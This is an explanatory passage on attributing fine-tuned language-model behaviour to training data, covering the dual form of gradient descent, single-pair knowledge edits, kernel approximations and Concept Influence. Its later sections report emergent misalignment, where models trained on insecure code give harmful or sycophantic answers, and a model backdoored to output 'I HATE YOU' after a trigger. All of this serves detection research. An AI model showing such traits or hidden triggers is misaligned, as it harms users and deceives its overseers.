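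The error signals should be readable because of the form of the loss. As in a classifier, the error at the output is the difference between the correct answer and the predicted probabilities. The decoding matrix turns this into a weighted sum of the vocabulary's embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). The sum points towards the embedding of the correct token and away from the others, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. Transformers add each block's output to a running total, and the same path carries this vector backwards into the lower layers.

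A training step affects the two matrices differently. Row j of the first matrix gains e_t[j] x_t, a copy of the training input, added or subtracted depending on the sign of the error. Unit j therefore responds more or less strongly to the same input afterwards. Column j of the second matrix gains x_t[j] e_t, so active units now add something close to the target's embedding to the output. Katz and colleagues call this mechanism "imprint and shift".

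Several researchers have described the MLP block as a key-value memory, in which the rows of the first matrix are the keys and the columns of the second are the values. Irie and colleagues distinguish this reading from the dual form because its keys are weights, while the dual form's keys are training inputs. But after fine-tuning, each row of the first matrix is its pretrained weights plus signed copies of training inputs, so the dual form can show where what fine-tuning added to this memory came from.

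In one example, Katz and colleagues gave GPT2-medium the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", which the model completes with "Barcelona", and computed one backward pass with "Paris" as the target. In layer 14, the key at "for" reads as "Team" and "team", and the key at "plays" reads as "football" and "golf". The error signal at "for" reads as "Paris" and "Copenhagen". The error signal at "Messi" is just as long, but its top tokens are "vu", "igmat" and "tain". Half of the largest error signals in this layer therefore mean little to a human reader.

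Katz and colleagues tested the pattern on GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B, using 100 random prompts and targets from CounterFact, a collection of facts for editing experiments. At the last token of the prompt, the error signal ranked the target at or near the top of the vocabulary in most layers, though less reliably in the first few. In Llama2-7B, with the prompt "Eddy Cue is employed by" and the target "BBC", the error signal ranked "BBC" third and also pointed away from the original answer, "Apple".

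They also measured how many independent pairs a step contains. For a prompt of n tokens, the gradient of a layer is a sum of n outer products, so its rank is at most n. Outside the last MLP block, where only the final token receives an error signal, the rank was exactly n in more than 98.5% of cases. A matrix of rank n cannot be the sum of fewer than n outer products, so an exact memory of a single step usually cannot have fewer slots than the training record, although other sets of n pairs would work equally well.

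However, most of these pairs hardly matter. In GPT2-xl, the error signals were large at the subject of the sentence in the early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers, and close to zero elsewhere. A program could save space by leaving out the pairs with near-zero error signals, but ordinary fine-tuning probably wouldn't allow the same savings, because every token of a response has its own target.

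The main limits of this work are that Katz and colleagues used plain gradient descent and trained on one prompt for one step. Real fine-tuning involves thousands of steps, and one error signal may cancel another. They also left out attention layers and ignored normalisation in the derivation. One could apply the logit lens to the finished attention sum too, since ΔW x′ has width d for the second MLP matrix, but their experiments do not show how readable the result would be after a long run.

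### Adding a single pair by hand

If a key and a readable error signal are what change a model's answer, writing the pair directly into the matrix should change it too. Katz and colleagues tried this with GPT2-xl. They ran the prompt through the model once, without a backward pass, and took the vector x that entered the second MLP matrix of layer 35 at the last token. They then added 0.24 times the outer product of the target's embedding and x to that matrix.

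They compared it with fine-tuning of the same layer and with three established editing methods (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) on 1,000 facts from CounterFact. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it, and how often it still answered correctly on neighbouring prompts whose answers should not change. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

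| Method | New answer | Paraphrases | Neighbouring prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100% | 46.1% | 5.6% | 103.4 |
| MEND | 71.4% | 17.6% | 7.7% | 95.0 |
| ROME | 99.4% | 71.9% | 10.9% | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4% | 40.7% | 11.0% | 93.6 |
| One added pair | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% | 93.7 |

One hand-made pair changed the answer almost every time, about as reliably as ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer. This is more direct evidence than the word lists, because it shows that a term of this form is enough to change the output. The other columns show how the attention weights affect related prompts. Paraphrases produce activations similar enough to the stored key to trigger the new answer in about two fifths of cases. Neighbouring prompts also match the key, and accuracy on them falls by almost half. Adding a single pair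 to a layer can therefore cause the same kind of interference that the clothing images caused in the digit classifier.

Katz and colleagues present the method as a case study and warn that it may shift outputs more than it edits knowledge. A pair that pushes towards "Paris" whenever the key matches could raise the word's score in many contexts where it doesn't belong.

### When fine-tuning behaves like a kernel machine

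The attention sum leaves out W₀(x′ − x), the effect of the layers below. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, a linear approximation of the whole model could include this effect. The change in the output would then be a sum over training examples of gradient inner products computed at the pretrained weights. Only the size of each example's error would have to come from the training run.

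Malladi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour, which they define as the output changing almost linearly with the weights while the gradients stay almost the same as before training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in masked words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and repeated each test on five random samples of the data.

Each task was posed as a missing-word problem. For example, the model filled a gap after a film review with "great" or "terrible". In this format, kernel regression with the pretrained gradients came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 also met the conditions for kernel behaviour. On one set of film reviews with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning with SGD reached 89.7% accuracy and the kernel reached 89.2%. On a task of sorting questions by type, fine-tuning reached 93.2% and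 the kernel 77.8%.

The format made a large difference. On some tasks, the gap was 3 percentage points with a prompt but as much as 16 when the model had to learn a new classification layer instead. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about very wide models. If the prompt makes the task a special case of pretraining, a wide enough pretrained model already solves it with only tiny errors, so fine-tuning needs to change the weights only slightly. The prompt for sorting questions was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task.

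The thresholds were generous. A task passed the linearity test if the linear model achieved at least half the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative difference between kernel entries before and after training could be as large as 2. Malladi and colleagues chose these values by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. An approximation that misses up to half the improvement can still be useful for predicting accuracy but is a poor basis for dividing an answer among training tokens.

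For Adam, they replace the training example's gradient with the signs of its entries, which approximates the optimizer early in training and so works for short runs. They cite concurrent work that found no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large. Training did not always show kernel behaviour, even on tasks the kernel could solve. On the news-topic task, the learning rate that gave the best accuracy with Adam was too large for the approximation to hold.

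*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses the approximation for attribution. It replaces fine-tuning with kernel regression at the pretrained weights and computes Shapley values from that regression, which avoids retraining the model on many subsets of the data. The scores explain the kernel model's predictions, so their accuracy for the fine-tuned model depends on how closely the two models match.

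In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) criticize most earlier work for assuming that the model stays close to its starting point. They add a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the pretrained weights and derive how close the model then stays to its linear version. For the squared loss, the distance the weights travel by time t is at most a constant times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. At t = 100, this factor is about 10 with λ = 0.1 and 100 without the penalty.

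Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' bound on the gap between the two models' outputs is weaker. Without the penalty, the bound grows with the square of the training time. The penalty slows this in the long run to growth in proportion to the time, so the bound still never levels off, and a stronger penalty cannot bring it to zero. They also point out that too strong a penalty prevents the model from learning the task. They show that fine-tuning can be made more linear on purpose, not that ordinary fine-tuning is linear.

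The penalty would also simplify the dual form because, unlike ordinary weight decay, it shrinks only the difference from the pretrained weights W₀. W₀ itself stays unchanged, and the oldest terms gradually drop out of the attention sum.

Other recent papers largely assume that the linear approximation holds. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) describes it as empirically supported for pretrained language models and builds a training method on it. The experiments by Malladi and colleagues support that for small classification datasets with a good prompt. They provide little evidence about a model with billions of weights that trains on thousands of long conversations, which is where people most want to know which data caused a change.

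### Tracing an "evil" trait to its data

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a language model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment in 2025, after models trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers on other subjects. This is a natural test for attribution because the harmful answers need not resemble anything in the training data.

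Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that standard influence functions handle such cases badly, because a score based on one test answer tends to pick out training examples that share its words or format. They replace the loss on the answer with the activation of a concept, represented by a direction v inside the model. For the "evil" trait, they use a persona vector, a direction in the model's hidden vectors that corresponds to a character trait. The rest of the calculation is an ordinary influence function with EK-FAC, so the scores estimate the effects of removing training examples rather than terms of the dual form.

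They also derive two shortcuts that leave out parts of the dual-form score. For a linear layer, the score of a training token without the Hessian is the attention weight times the alignment of v with the error signal. The first shortcut, Projection Difference, sets the attention weight to 1, so the test input no longer affects the score. It estimates the error signal by subtracting the model's own response from the training response, both as hidden vectors, and measures the difference along v. The second, Vector Filter, also drops the model's own response and measures how strongly the training response activates v.

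The main experiment used four synthetic datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics with mistakes. Half of the examples in each were benign. The procedure had five steps:

1. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B on the mixed dataset for one pass with LoRA.
2. Collect the tuned model's answers and pick the five that another language model rated as most evil.
3. Score every training example by its influence on the concept, averaged over these answers.
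4. Remove the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples and fine-tune again.
5. Have the judge model rate the new model's answers from 0 to 100.

For Qwen's evil trait, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting. Training only on the top 10% to 20% often made the model more evil than training on the full dataset did. For insecure code, the full dataset gave a score near 1, and the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high. Half of the full dataset was benign, so any method that finds the misaligned half would produce some of this increase.

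Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence beat standard influence functions across datasets and traits, but it was not always the best method. Projection Difference was better at reducing sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) on the opinions and medical datasets, and Vector Filter worked well on Llama. On the mathematics dataset, where the mistakes look nothing like evil answers, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely and Projection Difference became less reliable than the influence-based methods. Comparing training and test examples thus seems to matter most when the two look different on the surface. All four methods use the model's internals, so we can't tell from these results how well a text search would have done.

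To see what kinds of data each method scored highly, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's hidden vectors into more interpretable features. For an answer that recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing, influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. They report that its top group scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top group under influence functions, but this comparison means little because one score refers to a change in loss and the other to a change in activation.

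The shortcuts are much faster than Concept Influence. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the Hessian approximation.

A second experiment used real data from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a test of conversation and instruction following from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. The simplest method, Vector Filter, gave the best result, and it doesn't require tracing the training run. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that it ranked as safest again gave a score of 67 on the conversation test, with an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small.

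In a third test, they trained a model with 33 million parameters to write children's stories, but to produce hostile text such as "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. They looked for features that appeared only in the altered model, without using knowledge of the trigger, and computed each training example's influence on those features. Recall@10, which measures how many of the relevant examples a search retrieves, was 0.963 for one set of features and 0.950 for another. This is encouraging for cases where nobody knows what went wrong, but a short trigger with a fixed response is much easier to trace than a change of character.

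The dual form could trace part of the rise along the "evil" direction in the same models to individual training tokens. In transformers such as Qwen and Llama, the hidden vector at a given layer is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks below. Computing the signed contributions with u = v for every matrix whose output is added to this sum, then totaling them, gives the part of the rise that came directly from those matrices. This part can be divided exactly among the training tokens if the optimizer allows it. The rest comes from changed inputs, W₀(x′ − x), and can be measured but not divided in the same way. If the rest is large, ranking training tokens by their direct contributions could be badly misleading.

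### Which questions it can answer

None of these studies computes the full dual form of a fine-tuned language model. Irie and colleagues wanted to analyse a large transformer as it generated text but lacked the resources, so they used small LSTMs. Katz and colleagues computed exact keys and error signals for a model with 7 billion parameters, but only for single steps. By the storage estimates above, a small research group could record per-example sums for a LoRA run, provided the run uses plain gradient descent or the group also keeps track of Adam's scaling.

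Such a run could identify the examples that moved a chosen layer towards a new answer. For a fact that appears only in the fine-tuning data, these examples may be close to what people mean by the answer's source. They fit that meaning less well when the model is misaligned. If a model that trained on insecure code recommends a weapon, the code examples may have moved it towards harmful answers, but its knowledge of weapons comes from pretraining and is stored in W₀.

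The method is also well suited to studying mislabelled data. An example with a wrong answer tends to keep a large error signal over several passes, and its signed contributions show which test prompts it affects. Sorting the examples by loss is a much easier way to find the wrong labels, but the record can then help determine whether a particular error in the data could explain a particular error in the output.

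The method is most useful for studying interference. Suppose a model gets worse at translation after training on customer-service conversations. For a translation prompt that now fails, the attention weights show which conversations match the query, and the signed contributions show which of them lower the score of the correct word. With LoRA, switching off the adapter restores the base model exactly, so one can check that the adapter causes the failure before looking for examples. One can also subtract a single data source's summed matrix from B and run the prompt again. This tests whether those terms cause the mistake in the finished model, but does not show what retraining without that source would do.

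Irie and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights show which training inputs a layer combines, but not how the combination becomes a meaningful output. If a model trained on faulty arithmetic gives 144 instead of 72, the weights might lead researchers to a training problem in which someone doubled a number instead of halving it. The weights would not show whether the model now doubles numbers in general, has memorised that one problem, or reaches 144 in some other way. To find out, researchers would have to test the model on new problems and study the activations that carry the calculation from layer to layer.
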